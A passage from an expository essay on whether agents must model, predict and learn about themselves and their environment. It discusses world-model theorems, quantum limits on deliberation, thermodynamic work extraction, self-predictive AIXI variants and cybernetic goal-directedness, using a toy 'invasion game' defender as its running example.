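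They reply to the objection that this definition is too permissive by saying that richer features of agency can be added as higher levels. This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it weakens the case that agents must predict. A system can sort its percepts without predicting them, and without having the information about the effects of actions that a world model contains. So one could agree that every agent models its environment in this minimal sense and still deny that every agent predicts. If prediction were required, the electron and many simple organisms would probably no longer qualify as agents.

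Barzegar and colleagues' account is more helpful on what makes an internal state a model *of* something. They think action determines which represents which. The defender's bit represents the attacker's rule because the defender uses the bit in dealing with the attacker. Resemblance can't be enough, because if a map resembles a city, the city also resembles the map.

### Agents that compare possible actions

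Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, ask for much more. Their agent has to meet three conditions. It can construct a world model, it can work out from the model what each possible action would probably lead to, and it can be relied on to choose and carry out the one with the highest expected utility. The expected utility of action $i$ is

$$E_i=\sum_j p^i_j\,U^i_j,$$

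where $p^i_j$ is the probability of outcome $j$ if the agent takes that action and $U^i_j$ is how much the agent values the outcome. In their example, someone is deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. Rain has a probability of 0.8, getting wet is worth −10 and the exercise is worth 5. Walking is then worth −5 in the rain and 5 otherwise, so its expected utility is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3. She should take the bus if its expected utility is higher than that.

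A defender in the changing invasion game could choose in the same way. Suppose its record of recent rounds makes the straight rule 80% likely, and it values a block at 1 and a failure at 0. Going with the arrow has an expected utility of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74, and going against it 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26. If the defender's goal changed to letting attackers through, it could use the same predictions to reverse its move at once. A basic learner would need many new rewards to outweigh its old ones. This flexibility is the best reason to think that prediction matters for agency.

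Adlam and colleagues present the conditions as an account of the agency people show when they deliberate, and allow that other fields may need other concepts. They grant that people rarely calculate expected utilities and often fail to maximise them. Among other evidence, they cite experiments in which people's sense of agency was strongest when they had alternative actions with distinct outcomes. This finding supports a link between deliberation and the human experience of agency, but it gives little reason to deny agency to a system that never deliberates.

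Adlam and colleagues use the conditions to argue that a purely quantum system can't be an agent. To deliberate, an agent has to copy information from its environment into a model, then copy the model for each action it considers. An ordinary defender can do this by reading its memory as often as needed, but the no-cloning theorem says that no device can copy every quantum state. Suppose a device correctly copies the states $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$. Because quantum operations are linear, it turns the superposition $\alpha|0\rangle+\beta|1\rangle$ into $\alpha|0\rangle|0\rangle+\beta|1\rangle|1\rangle$. Two copies would be $(\alpha|0\rangle+\beta|1\rangle)(\alpha|0\rangle+\beta|1\rangle)$, which is a different state unless $\alpha$ or $\beta$ is zero. Adlam and colleagues also show that, even if the environment supplied unlimited identical copies, no quantum operation could reliably pick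 the better of two simulated actions and carry it out.

The argument doesn't apply to systems that act on a single calculation, since they don't need to copy anything. It therefore shows what deliberation requires, and agency requires the same only if agents must deliberate.

### A theorem about general agents

Even someone who rejects these definitions could think that capable agents need a world model in practice. The roboticist Rodney Brooks disagreed, proposing that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise without any internal representation of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) offer a proof against his view in *General agents contain world models*. They show that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, one can calculate from its policy how its environment works. They assume nothing about how the agent was built or trained, or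 whether it has consistent beliefs and preferences.

The environment is a controlled Markov process, like Little and Sommer's maze, with one transition table for each action. The proof requires that:

- there are finitely many states and at least two actions;
- the agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions (the process is "communicating");
- the transition probabilities stay the same over time;
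- the agent observes the state at every step.

The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, a deterministic rule that takes the history so far and a goal and returns an action. The simplest goals are to reach some state now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of these, and its depth is the number of simple goals in the sequence. Sequences can be joined with "or". For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a machine through a fixed series of operations or to find an engineer and raise the alarm.

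For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the highest probability that any policy could achieve. If $\delta=0$, the agent is optimal. If $\delta=0.5$ and the best possible policy would succeed 40% of the time, the agent has to succeed at least 20% of the time.

### Reading a probability off the agent's choices

A simplified invasion game shows how the proof works. Suppose the rule is always straight and the state records only whether the defender blocked the last attack. The defender can go with the arrow or against it. It slips as often as before, so going with the arrow blocks the attack with probability 0.9. An observer doesn't know this probability but can give the defender goals and watch its first move.

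The observer's goals concern ten trials. In each trial, the defender has just let an attacker through and now goes with the arrow. (Between trials it can go against the arrow until another attacker gets past.) The observer then picks a number $k$ and lets the defender achieve either of two goals:

- go with the arrow on the first move, then block in at most $k$ of the ten trials;
- go against the arrow on the first move, then block in more than $k$ of them.

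The first move only declares which goal the defender is pursuing. The number of blocks in ten trials follows a binomial distribution, which gives these probabilities:

| $k$ | At most $k$ blocks | More than $k$ blocks | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.070 | 0.930 | against the arrow |
| 8 | 0.264 | 0.736 | against the arrow |
| 9 | 0.651 | 0.349 | with the arrow |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | with the arrow |

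As the observer raises $k$ from 0, an optimal defender switches its first move at $k=9$. The observer divides 9 by 10 and gets 0.9, the correct probability. (The answer is exact because 0.9 happens to be a multiple of a tenth.)

A less reliable defender may choose the less likely goal, but only if that goal's probability is at least $1-\delta$ times the other's. With $\delta=0.2$, the defender must still switch at 9. With $\delta=0.5$, either first move is acceptable at $k=9$, because 0.349 is more than half of 0.651. The defender might then switch at 9 or at 10, so the observer's estimate would be 0.9 or 1.

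The defender has to commit before the first trial, so it can't find out by experiment which goal is easier. Its competence therefore depends on information about the probability. The observer can estimate the whole transition table without looking at the defender's memory, by repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome.

### How accurate the recovered model is

Let $p$ be the true probability that a given action leads from one given state to another, and let $\hat p$ be the observer's estimate of it. Richens and colleagues prove that, for $n>1$,

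$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The bound comes from the agent's guarantee at the switching point $k^*$. If $N$ is the number of trials and $X$ is the number of successes, the guarantee implies that $X\le k^*$ and $X\ge k^*$ each have probability at least $(1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$, so $k^*$ can't lie far into either tail of the distribution of $X$. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality then puts $k^*$ within $\sqrt{Np(1-p)/(1-\delta)}$ of the mean, $Np$. Dividing by $N$ gives a bound on the error of the estimate. A goal with $N$ trials has depth $n=2N+1$, because the first move counts once and every trial counts twice, and substituting this gives the bound above.

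For the ten trials in the example, the depth is 21 and the error is at most 0.095 if the defender is optimal and 0.134 if $\delta=0.5$. To guarantee an error below 0.01, the observer would need goals with more than 900 trials if the defender is optimal, and about 9,000 if it succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy. So even a poor agent contains an accurate model, provided that its guarantee extends to long enough goals. For small $\delta$ and large $n$, the error shrinks faster, as the sum of a term proportional to $\delta/\sqrt n$ and one proportional to $1/n$.

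The model can miss rare events. If an action had a 1% chance of some outcome, an observer estimating that chance from an optimal agent's choices about ten trials would put it at zero. The error would be only one percentage point, but the agent might know nothing about an outcome that could be very important.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random exploration, using longer records to produce more competent agents. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the bound gave no useful guarantee. But the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is now the greatest depth at which the agents still did well on average. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on competence at every goal, although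 the environment tested was very small.

### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

Many agents choose partly at random, and most can't observe the full state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

For agents that choose at random, the proof requires $\delta$ to be below one half. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between the observer's two goals would always achieve at least half the best possible success rate, and the observer could learn nothing from its choices. Below that threshold, the agent has to favour the easier goal whenever the difference is large enough. The error still shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, but the bound is looser than for deterministic agents.

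The extension to hidden states is relevant to the changing invasion game, where the defender never sees the rule in force. Cifuentes shows that the result still holds if the agent receives only partial observations while its goals concern the true states. He finds this counterintuitive, since it covers agents that cannot tell any of the states apart. The result holds even for them because the goals in the proof have no time limit. An agent that wanders at random will eventually complete its trials, so it needs knowledge only for its first choice, and it may achieve the goal without noticing.

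The result can fail if the goals concern only what the agent observes. For example, when all states look the same, an agent can be optimal for such goals without any information about the transition probabilities. The extended theorem therefore applies to a defender in the changing game only if the defender is competent at goals about the hidden rule. Cifuentes leaves open what one could recover from a defender whose goals concern only arrows and blocks.

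Cifuentes also greatly reduces the range of goals that the agent has to master. In the formal language, "block in at most 19 of 22 trials" is a list of every permitted order of blocks and failures. Together with the opposite goal, the list has $2^{22}$ entries, or about 4 million. He uses goals with only two entries, such as "fail in the next trial" or "block in the next $s$ trials". An optimal defender in the simplified game prefers 21 blocks in a row to one failure, because $0.9^{21}\approx 0.109$ is more than 0.1. It prefers one failure to 22 blocks in a row, because $0.9^{22}\approx 0.098$ is less than 0.1. From these two choices, the observer can infer that the probability of failure lies between about 0.0996 and 0.103. With 22 trials, the original method would only place it between about 0.075 and 0.12.

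In general, the new method has an error of order $\log n/n$ for deterministic agents with $\delta$ below one half. Ignoring constants, this is about 0.001 for $n=10{,}000$, compared with 0.01 for $1/\sqrt n$. This is an improvement only for imperfect agents, since the analysis by Richens and colleagues already gives an error of order $1/n$ for optimal ones. The number of goals the agent must master grows exponentially with depth, rather than doubly exponentially as in the original theorem. However, Richens and colleagues point out that their proof uses only about $n$ goals. Compared with that proof, the new method makes each goal exponentially shorter.

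### Agents the theorem leaves out

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent with a single goal. However well the hard-wired defender does while the signs stay constant, its policy contains no information about what would happen if it went against the arrow. The observer can extract a model only by comparing what an agent does under different goals.

The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for all goals about the next step even if its policy places no limits on the individual transition probabilities. In the simplified game, such a defender goes with the arrow if it wants to block the next attack and against the arrow if it wants to let the attacker through. It would make the same choices if the probabilities of blocking were 0.02 and 0.01 rather than 0.9 and 0.1, so its choices show which move is better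 but not how likely either is to work. If very simple organisms act only on immediate prospects, they could be agents without a world model in the theorem's sense.

The theorem's most important omission may be agents that are still learning. It applies only to agents whose performance guarantee holds from the first move, and a learner can't reliably choose the easier of two goals before it has tried anything. Richens and colleagues accept that where nobody can learn a good model in advance, agents will have to learn as they go and can't guarantee success at goals with many steps. The theorem therefore describes what a competent agent has at the end of its training, and it would be odd to say that it became an agent only then.

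The theorem of Richens and colleagues supports the claim that a general agent must predict its environment, but not their conclusion that it "must have learned" a model. The proof concerns only the agent's policy, not how the agent came to have it. Engineers could write the transition table and a planning procedure into a device, and the theorem would apply just as well. If Räz is right that a system can own a mechanism only by learning it, this device would have an excellent world model but no agency.

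Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove only that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it or knows what it contains. The information could be spread across the agent's responses to thousands of goals, with no part of its memory devoted to any particular probability. Adlam and colleagues cite the theorem in support of their conditions and infer that a neural network trained on complex enough data in effect employs a model. That inference goes further than the proof. Their conditions require an agent to evaluate its options with the model, and an observer's ability to reconstruct a model doesn't show that the agent does this.

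Some agents are also badly mistaken about the world. A defender that is convinced the rule is straight when it is crossed may let almost every attacker through, yet it still seems to act on its predictions. Richens and colleagues have a variant of the theorem for such cases, in which the agent only has to do well according to its own model. The observer's procedure then recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't be used to show that agents need one.

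The theorem supports a claim about all agents only if we add the premise that an agent must be competent at many goals that take many steps. This premise is plausible for the flexible agency that people have, and perhaps for the systems that AI researchers call general agents, but much less plausible for a locust in a swarm.

### Adapting to a different environment

The theorem concerns new goals in a constant environment. Richens and Everitt (2024) had earlier proved a result about changes in the environment. As Richens and colleagues describe it, an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model, which represents how variables influence one another.

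They argue that this takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose two features of the environment vary together at every step. A transition table records how often each combination occurs, but it usually fits equally well whether the first feature causes the second or the second causes the first. An agent can still use the table to plan perfectly for any goal, because it only needs to know what will happen after each of its actions.

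In the invasion game, the attacker's plan determines the arrow. If somebody else repainted the arrow, the attacker would still go where it had planned. A defender that knew only how often arrows and directions occur together could misread the repainted arrow, while one that knew the causal order would ignore it. So if agency requires coping with such changes, an accurate transition table isn't enough.

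### Prediction as a source of energy

A different argument for prediction comes from thermodynamics. If a physical bit is known to be 0, one can let it become random and, under ideal conditions, convert heat from its surroundings into a small amount of work. At temperature $T$, this yields at most $k_BT\ln 2$, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. Resetting a random bit to 0 requires at least that much work. A system can therefore extract work from a predictable input, but only if it can predict that input.

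Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *The Work Capacity of Channels with Memory*, apply this to agents that exchange percepts and actions with an environment. Agent and environment both have finite memories, and together they form a joint chain. The agent's memory is in contact with a heat bath at constant temperature, all its states have the same energy, and the agent processes information as efficiently as the second law of thermodynamics allows. Under these assumptions, the average work it can extract per round, in units of $k_BT\ln 2$, is

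$$\big\langle H(A_t\mid M_t)-H(S_t\mid M_t)\big\rangle_t.$$

Here $H(S_t\mid M_t)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about the next percept given the agent's memory, and $H(A_t\mid M_t)$ is the uncertainty about its current action given the same memory. The brackets stand for the long-run average. The agent gains work when its memory predicts its percepts well, and loses work when its memory contains information about its own actions.

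Suppose an agent sees the rule of the changing invasion game directly in each round and can't influence it. If it has no memory, each percept is like a fair coin toss, with an uncertainty of 1 bit. Random actions also have an uncertainty of 1 bit, so the agent gains nothing. If it remembers the previous rule, it knows that the next one will be the same with probability 0.95, and the uncertainty falls to about 0.286 bits. It can then extract up to 0.714 units of work per round, or about $2\times10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature.

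Fiderer and colleagues consider environments in which actions do not affect percepts and the agent could in principle track the hidden state from what it observes. They prove that an agent in such an environment extracts the maximum work exactly when its memory predicts its percepts as well as possible and it acts at random without remembering its actions. Boyd and colleagues had earlier shown this for inputs whose statistics stay constant, and the new proof also covers inputs whose statistics change.

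Matters are different when the agent's actions affect what it perceives. Fiderer and colleagues describe an environment with two actions and two percepts, 0 and 1. Action 0 always leads to percept 0, and action 1 leads to either percept with equal probability. To predict its percepts as well as possible, an agent has to remember which action it has just taken, and this costs more than the prediction is worth. Their formula gives the following values:

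| Agent | Work per round, in units of $k_BT\ln 2$ |
|---|---|
| Takes action 0 with probability 0.71, remembers nothing | 0.272 (the maximum) |
| Takes each action half the time, remembers nothing | 0.189 |
| Predicts its percepts as well as possible | at most 0 |

The predictive agent can break even only by always taking action 0. Whenever it takes action 1, it incurs a loss from a percept that it can't predict, and its record of the action leaves it nothing to gain.

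An agent can be inefficient, so the energetic argument could at most explain why evolution or engineers would favour systems that predict. Even that explanation is well supported only for a system that observes a process it can't influence. When a system's actions affect what it perceives, as one would expect of an agent, predicting as much as possible can waste energy.

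## The claim that an agent must learn about itself

A defender that compares its options needs to know at least one fact about itself, which is how often its moves come out reversed. When the straight rule was 80% likely, going with the arrow had an expected utility of 0.74, given that the defender's moves come out reversed one time in ten. If they were reversed more often, the same beliefs about the attacker would have given a lower expected utility. So perhaps an agent has to learn about itself as well as its environment.

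An agent learning about itself might learn what its actions do, how reliable its parts are, or what it will do later. A new driver, for example, finds out what the pedals do, notices that she brakes too late, and judges whether she'll be too tired to drive home. She could know any of these without the others, so each needs a separate argument that an agent must learn it.

### Finding out what actions do

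In the mazes of Little and Sommer, the agent has four moves and doesn't know at first which of them leads up, down, left or right. Because a move doesn't always have the same result, the agent has to try each one more than once. The environment is a controllable Markov chain, so learning what the actions do means estimating a transition table for each action.

Little and Sommer measure how much the agent still has to learn by its *missing information*. For one action in one state, let $p$ be the true probabilities of the possible outcomes and $\hat p$ the agent's estimate. The missing information, in bits, is

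$$D(p\,\|\,\hat p)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{\hat p(x)},$$

and they add this up over all states and actions. Suppose the signs stay straight and a defender wants to know how often going with the arrow blocks the attack. The true answer is 0.9. If the defender starts as though it had already seen one block and one failure, its first estimate is 0.5 and it lacks 0.531 bits. After nine blocks and one failure its estimate is 10/12, and it lacks only 0.026 bits.

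An agent can't calculate its missing information, because it doesn't know $p$. But Little and Sommer prove that it can calculate how much the next observation should reduce it on average. If $\hat p^{+x}$ is the estimate it would have after seeing outcome $x$, the expected reduction is

$$\sum_x \hat p(x)\,D(\hat p^{+x}\,\|\,\hat p).$$

For the defender, the expected reduction is 0.082 bits before the first trial and 0.004 bits after the ten trials. To learn, an agent can therefore pick the action with the largest expected reduction. But it can only act in its current state, and the most informative actions may be available in other states. Little and Sommer compared agents that acted at random, agents that greedily took the most informative action available, and agents that planned about ten steps ahead to reach informative states.

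| Environment | Greedy choice compared with random choice | Planning ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 states, any action can lead to any state | no better | no better, since random choice is already close to the best possible |
| Maze of 36 rooms | no better | much better |
| 20 states, each action leads to one, two or three of them | better | better still |

Agents that explored well were also better at finding their way and collecting rewards afterwards. This fits the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which gives good reason to think that agents need information about what actions do, though only if they are competent at many long goals.

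It is less clear that this information is about the agent. If the agent tries to move but stays in the same room, it may have hit a wall or its legs may have misfired. The transition table records how often the agent stays in the room, but not which of these was the cause.

### A motor that reverses moves

The invasion game makes this ambiguity exact. Suppose the defender doesn't know how often its motor reverses its moves. As before, it finds out whether it blocked the attacker but not which door it reached. Two quite different situations then give the same results:

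| Situation | Chance of a block when going with the arrow | Chance of a block when going against it |
|---|---|---|
| Straight signs, moves reversed with probability 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Crossed signs, moves reversed with probability 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

In general, let $\sigma$ be 1 if the signs are straight and −1 if they are crossed, and let $\mu=1-2q$, where $q$ is the probability that a move comes out reversed. A defender that follows the arrow blocks with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sigma\mu$. The results depend only on the product $\sigma\mu$, so the defender can't find out the sign of either factor. No experiment can help, because $(\sigma,\mu)$ and $(-\sigma,-\mu)$ give every possible history the same probability. If the defender thought these two cases equally likely at the start, it should still think so after any number of rounds.

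The same is true when the rule changes. If we swap "straight" and "crossed" in every round and replace 0.1 by 0.9, the probabilities of the defender's observations stay the same. The defender can still learn how far its motor is from pure chance. A round looks straight if the defender went with the arrow and blocked, or went against it and failed, and looks crossed otherwise. Two successive rounds look alike with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot 0.9\,\mu^2$, which is 0.788 for a motor that reverses 10% of moves and 0.572 for one that reverses 30%. So a defender with a long enough record can work out that its motor reverses either 10% or 90% of its moves, but not which.

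To play well, the defender only has to track whether following the arrow is currently working, and one bit of memory can hold its best guess. That bit doesn't distinguish a fact about the defender from a fact about the world, and making that distinction wouldn't improve its play in this game.

### The same motor in a second task

Suppose the defender has a different task but the same motor. A lamp lights up over one of two doors, and the defender has to go to that door. It understands the lamp, so the only thing it doesn't know is whether its motor does what it intends. If it tries to go there, it arrives with probability 0.9 with the good motor and 0.1 with the bad one.

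The defender's experience in the invasion game does not help it reach the lamp. Even after blocking thousands of attacks, a defender that thinks both explanations equally likely has an even chance of reaching the lamp at its first attempt. One that wrongly attributes its motor's effects to the signs will fail nine times out of ten. But a single success makes the good motor nine times as likely as the bad one, so when the defender returns to the invasion game, it also knows what the arrows probably mean.

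The difference also matters within the first game if only one of the two factors changes. Suppose a defender has learned to go with the arrow, and an engineer then fits a new motor that reverses 10% of moves. If the old motor also reversed 10%, going with the arrow still blocks 90% of attacks. If the old motor reversed 90%, the signs must have been crossed, and going with the arrow now blocks only 10%.

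A defender could also treat every task separately and relearn from scratch. This costs little if tasks last for hundreds of rounds. If every task comes up only once, however, it never gets past its first attempt, so it succeeds half the time, while a defender that carries over what it knows about its motor succeeds almost nine times in ten. (A defender that could see where its moves ended up would have an easier time. Two moves that went as intended would favour the good motor by 81 to 1.)

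### Why the picture must be coarse

The invasion game alone took one bit of memory, but both jobs together take two bits, one for the signs and one for the motor. A system with $k$ internal states can distinguish at most $k$ alternatives, so a defender with one bit of memory cannot store both.

No finite system can escape this limit by adding memory, because each added internal state also increases the number of joint states to represent. If a system has $k$ internal states and its environment has $n$, there are $kn$ joint states, assuming that every combination can occur. When $n$ is at least 2, $kn$ is greater than $k$, so the system can't have a separate internal state for each joint state. Each internal state must represent $n$ joint states on average. The one-bit defender has two internal states and the joint chain has eight, so the average is four. A second bit would give the defender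 four internal states and the joint chain sixteen, so the average would still be four.

The limit applies to tracking the present state of the whole. A system can still store a compact description of the laws, and it may still act well. The product $\sigma\mu$ is a coarse summary that loses nothing relevant to the invasion game. Requiring agents to have a complete model of themselves in their world would therefore exclude every finite agent, but finite agents can have some information about themselves.

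### Predicting one's own later choices

An agent's best action now can depend on what it will do later. In a three-round invasion game where the defender learns its score only at the end, the defender may give up the first round to find out which rule is in force. If it uses what it found, it blocks with probability 0.86 in the second round and 0.824 in the third, when the rule has had another chance to flip.

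| Plan | Expected blocks |
|---|---|
| Defend in all three rounds | 1.5 |
| Inspect the rule, then use it | 1.684 |
| Inspect the rule, then ignore it | 1.0 |

Inspecting is a good idea only if the defender will use the result. If the defender thinks it will do so with probability $u$, inspecting is worth $1+0.684u$, so $u$ has to be above about 0.73 for inspecting to be the better choice.

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, build an agent around this kind of self-prediction. Their starting point is AIXI, an idealised agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives more weight to simpler ones, and plans exhaustively for the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. Their variant, Self-AIXI, has a similar mixture $\xi$ of possible environments and a second mixture $\zeta$ of policies that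 it might itself be following. It updates $\zeta$ by watching its own actions. After history $h$ it chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a),$$

which is the reward it expects if it takes $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. It therefore optimises only one step. But each choice is at least as good as what $\zeta$ predicted, and $\zeta$ learns from these better choices, so the next step starts from a better prediction. Repeated often enough, this can do the work of planning far ahead.

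Catt and colleagues prove that the expected difference in value between Self-AIXI and AIXI goes to zero over time. In experiments with simplified versions, the self-predicting agent did better than the planning agent in three environments and equally well in two. The proof assumes that the true environment is among those in $\xi$, that Self-AIXI's own policy is among those in $\zeta$, and that the agent is "sensible off-policy". This last condition means, roughly, that a single unusual action must not greatly widen the gap between the best the agent could do from there and what its self-model predicts. Catt and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that this condition holds apart from some exotic cases.

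The three-round game shows what can go wrong without this condition. Suppose the self-model predicts that the defender will follow the arrow whatever it finds out. Inspecting then seems worth only 1.0, so the defender never inspects. If it did, it would use the result, and the prediction would turn out false. The best possible result and the predicted one are the same after an ordinary first move, but differ by 0.684 blocks after an inspection. Looking two steps ahead wouldn't be enough either, since inspecting would then seem worth 0.86 + 0.5 = 1.36. A defender that planned all three rounds would inspect at once.

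This last defender doesn't need a self-model, because it works out its later choices along with its present one and so assumes that they will be good. AIXI, the standard that Self-AIXI has to reach, does the same. Self-prediction is therefore a substitute for planning, and agents need it only if they can't plan as far ahead as their goals require. This is probably true of all real agents for some of their goals. Even the invasion game has eight combinations of arrow, move and result per round, which gives about $10^{18}$ possible histories over 20 rounds. But a simple organism that never bases a present choice on a later one needs neither planning nor self-prediction.

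### One model of agent and environment

Self-AIXI learns about its policy only from its actions, and about its environment only from its percepts. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, think this separation is a mistake, because an agent is part of the world, and other agents in it may be trying to predict what it will do. Their agents have a single mixture of "universes", each of which predicts actions and percepts together. After every action and every percept, the agent shifts weight to the universes that predicted it better. The mixture therefore serves as both a self-model and an environment model.

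The agent's choice can then be evidence about something it doesn't influence. Suppose the agent plays a one-off game against a copy of itself. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. If the copy makes the same choice with probability $c$, cooperating has an expected payoff of $2c$ and defecting $3-2c$, so the agent cooperates when $c$ is above 0.75. Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because the agent's choice has no effect on the copy, and defecting gives the agent 1 more whatever the copy does.

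This makes a difference only if the agent's initial beliefs allow that its policy and its environment may be related. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if those beliefs treat the two as independent, the agent behaves exactly like one with separate models. They also find, as with AIXI, that an agent that plans without limit doesn't use its self-model to choose actions, while agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead rely on it.

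Meulemans and colleagues' main guarantee is that the agent's predictions of both its percepts and its own actions converge to the truth. This requires the agent's mixture of possible universes to give at least some fixed share of its weight to the true universe, which includes the agent itself. This condition, called a "grain of truth", is hard to meet because the agent's policy depends on its beliefs, and its beliefs have to include that policy. For instance, an agent that always did the opposite of what it predicted could never predict itself with certainty, though it could consistently give each of two moves a probability of one half. Meulemans and colleagues use randomness in a similar way to construct mixtures that meet the condition. The resulting agents are incomputable, and the researchers expect practical approximations to violate the condition.

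They also report that the "sensible off-policy" condition fails for mixtures over all computable universes. An agent can do without the condition by planning further ahead over time, but then it depends less and less on its self-model. Accurate predictions also don't guarantee good choices. For any fixed deterministic policy, there are beliefs that make the policy look optimal and that experience never contradicts, because the agent, like the defender that never inspects the rule, never tries anything else.

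Predicting actions and percepts together can even make an agent worse at learning what its actions do. Suppose each percept repeats the agent's last action, and the agent has two hypotheses. The first assigns a probability of 0.9 to each action the agent takes and 0.6 to each percept it receives. The second assigns 0.5 to each action but predicts every percept with certainty. Each round multiplies the first hypothesis's weight by 0.54 and the second's by 0.5, so if they start equal, the first has about 2,200 times the weight of the second after 100 rounds. The agent then gives almost all its weight to the hypothesis that better predicts its own actions, even though the other describes its environment correctly.

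A richer mixture would include a hypothesis that gets both right, but this isn't always enough. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) proves that a mixture of all computable hypotheses can fail to learn this copying environment if an adversary picks the actions. A standard correction, which rescales the predictions so that they add up to 1, lets the agent learn any deterministic environment. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether an agent's own choices would ever cause the failure.

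### When the environment can change the agent

So far, any fault in the motor has been constant. Miles (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, points out that standard methods of learning from reward assume that nothing can destroy the agent or alter its sensors, actuators or learning algorithm, but real robots break and software can be infected by viruses. His model lets the environment change all of these parts. Because the state then includes them, the agent and environment together again form a Markov chain. He describes toy problems in which standard methods fail to settle on a good policy, and a simple algorithm that can learn to tell helpful changes to itself from harmful ones, though only under ideal conditions.

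Suppose the defender's motor in the invasion game switches between its good and bad condition with probability 0.01 a round. The defender can treat this as if the attacker switched its rule slightly more often. The product $\sigma\mu$ changes sign when either the rule or the motor switches but not both, so the probability of a sign change rises from 0.05 to 0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.059.

Over a long series of lamps, however, a defender without memory succeeds only half the time, as in the changing invasion game. To do better, it has to remember something that carries information about its motor. Its designers can't build this information in because the motor keeps changing. This is the best case for saying that a system must learn about itself. If the motor were always good, a defender that headed for the lamp would succeed 90% of the time without any record of its own reliability.

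One can still object that the defender has learned about the world rather than about itself. The lamp task with a changeable motor is mathematically the same as the invasion game with changeable signs, with the lamp in place of the arrow and a reversed motor in place of the crossed rule. If we count only the memory as the agent, the motor belongs to the environment and the lamp task requires no self-knowledge. The reason to count the motor as part of the defender is that the defender keeps its motor, but not the signs, when the task changes.

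An agent therefore needs separate information about its own reliability only if it uses the same changeable parts for different tasks and each task is too short to learn from scratch. People and most animals, whose bodies grow, tire and get injured, meet these conditions. A defender that only ever guards one wall does not, so anyone who denies that it is an agent needs a reason other than its failure to learn about itself.

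## The claim that an agent must correct its errors

A defender will sometimes be wrong, however much it has learned about the signs and its own motor, because either can change without warning. Some authors think that correcting its errors is what makes a system an agent, but they don't all mean the same kind of correction. A thermostat corrects the temperature of a room but has no beliefs to revise, and a memory chip can repair data that nobody will ever act on. Goal correction, belief correction and memory protection therefore need separate arguments.

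### Acting to reach a target

The argument for goal correction comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn call the explanation of purpose probably the most important innovation of cybernetics. Purpose had seemed unscientific because a goal is a future state, which can't cause anything in the present. A feedback loop avoids this problem because it responds to a present difference between a reading and a set value with an action that reduces it.

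The psychologist William Powers built perceptual control theory, a general theory of behaviour, on feedback loops. He held that organisms control what they perceive rather than how they move. A driver in a gusty wind constantly adjusts the wheel to keep her view of the lane nearly the same. A thermostat likewise controls its own reading, so if someone holds a candle under the sensor, the heating stays off while the room gets cold. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) cites Powers and Heylighen for the control theorist's view that target values and negative feedback are enough for minimal agency.

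Hallgren's example is a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest path to food through a maze. In the control theorist's model, each segment $i$ of its network of tubes has a density $\rho_i$ and a target density $\rho_i^*$, and

$$\frac{d\rho_i}{dt}=\alpha(\rho_i^*-\rho_i)+\beta\sum_{j}(\rho_j-\rho_i),$$

where the sum covers the neighbouring segments. The $\alpha$ term pulls a segment towards its target, and the $\beta$ term evens out differences between neighbours. The model has no memory beyond the present densities. It also doesn't guarantee that any segment reaches its target. Two connected segments with targets 1 and 0 settle at 2/3 and 1/3 if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal.

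For a segment without neighbours, the equation describes only a deviation that shrinks at a rate proportional to its size. A cup of coffee cools in the same way, with room temperature in place of the target, so the equation doesn't distinguish a goal from a resting point. Heylighen and Joslyn answer that a stable system returns to equilibrium without effort, whereas a goal-directed one has to work to maintain a state that wouldn't otherwise be an equilibrium. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, similarly interprets a goal as a "far-from-equilibrium attractor", a state that a system tends towards but can't maintain without a supply of energy.

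This requirement excludes the coffee but not a thermostat with a heater. One response is to accept thermostats as very simple agents. CLEA's *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, which describes a Brussels research project, lists thermostats with hearts and immune cells among the systems that show "goal-directed or agentic, self-correcting behaviour". The entry on Principia Cybernetica Web gives a more cautious account, in which thermostats have goals but are not autonomous, because their designers chose the goals.

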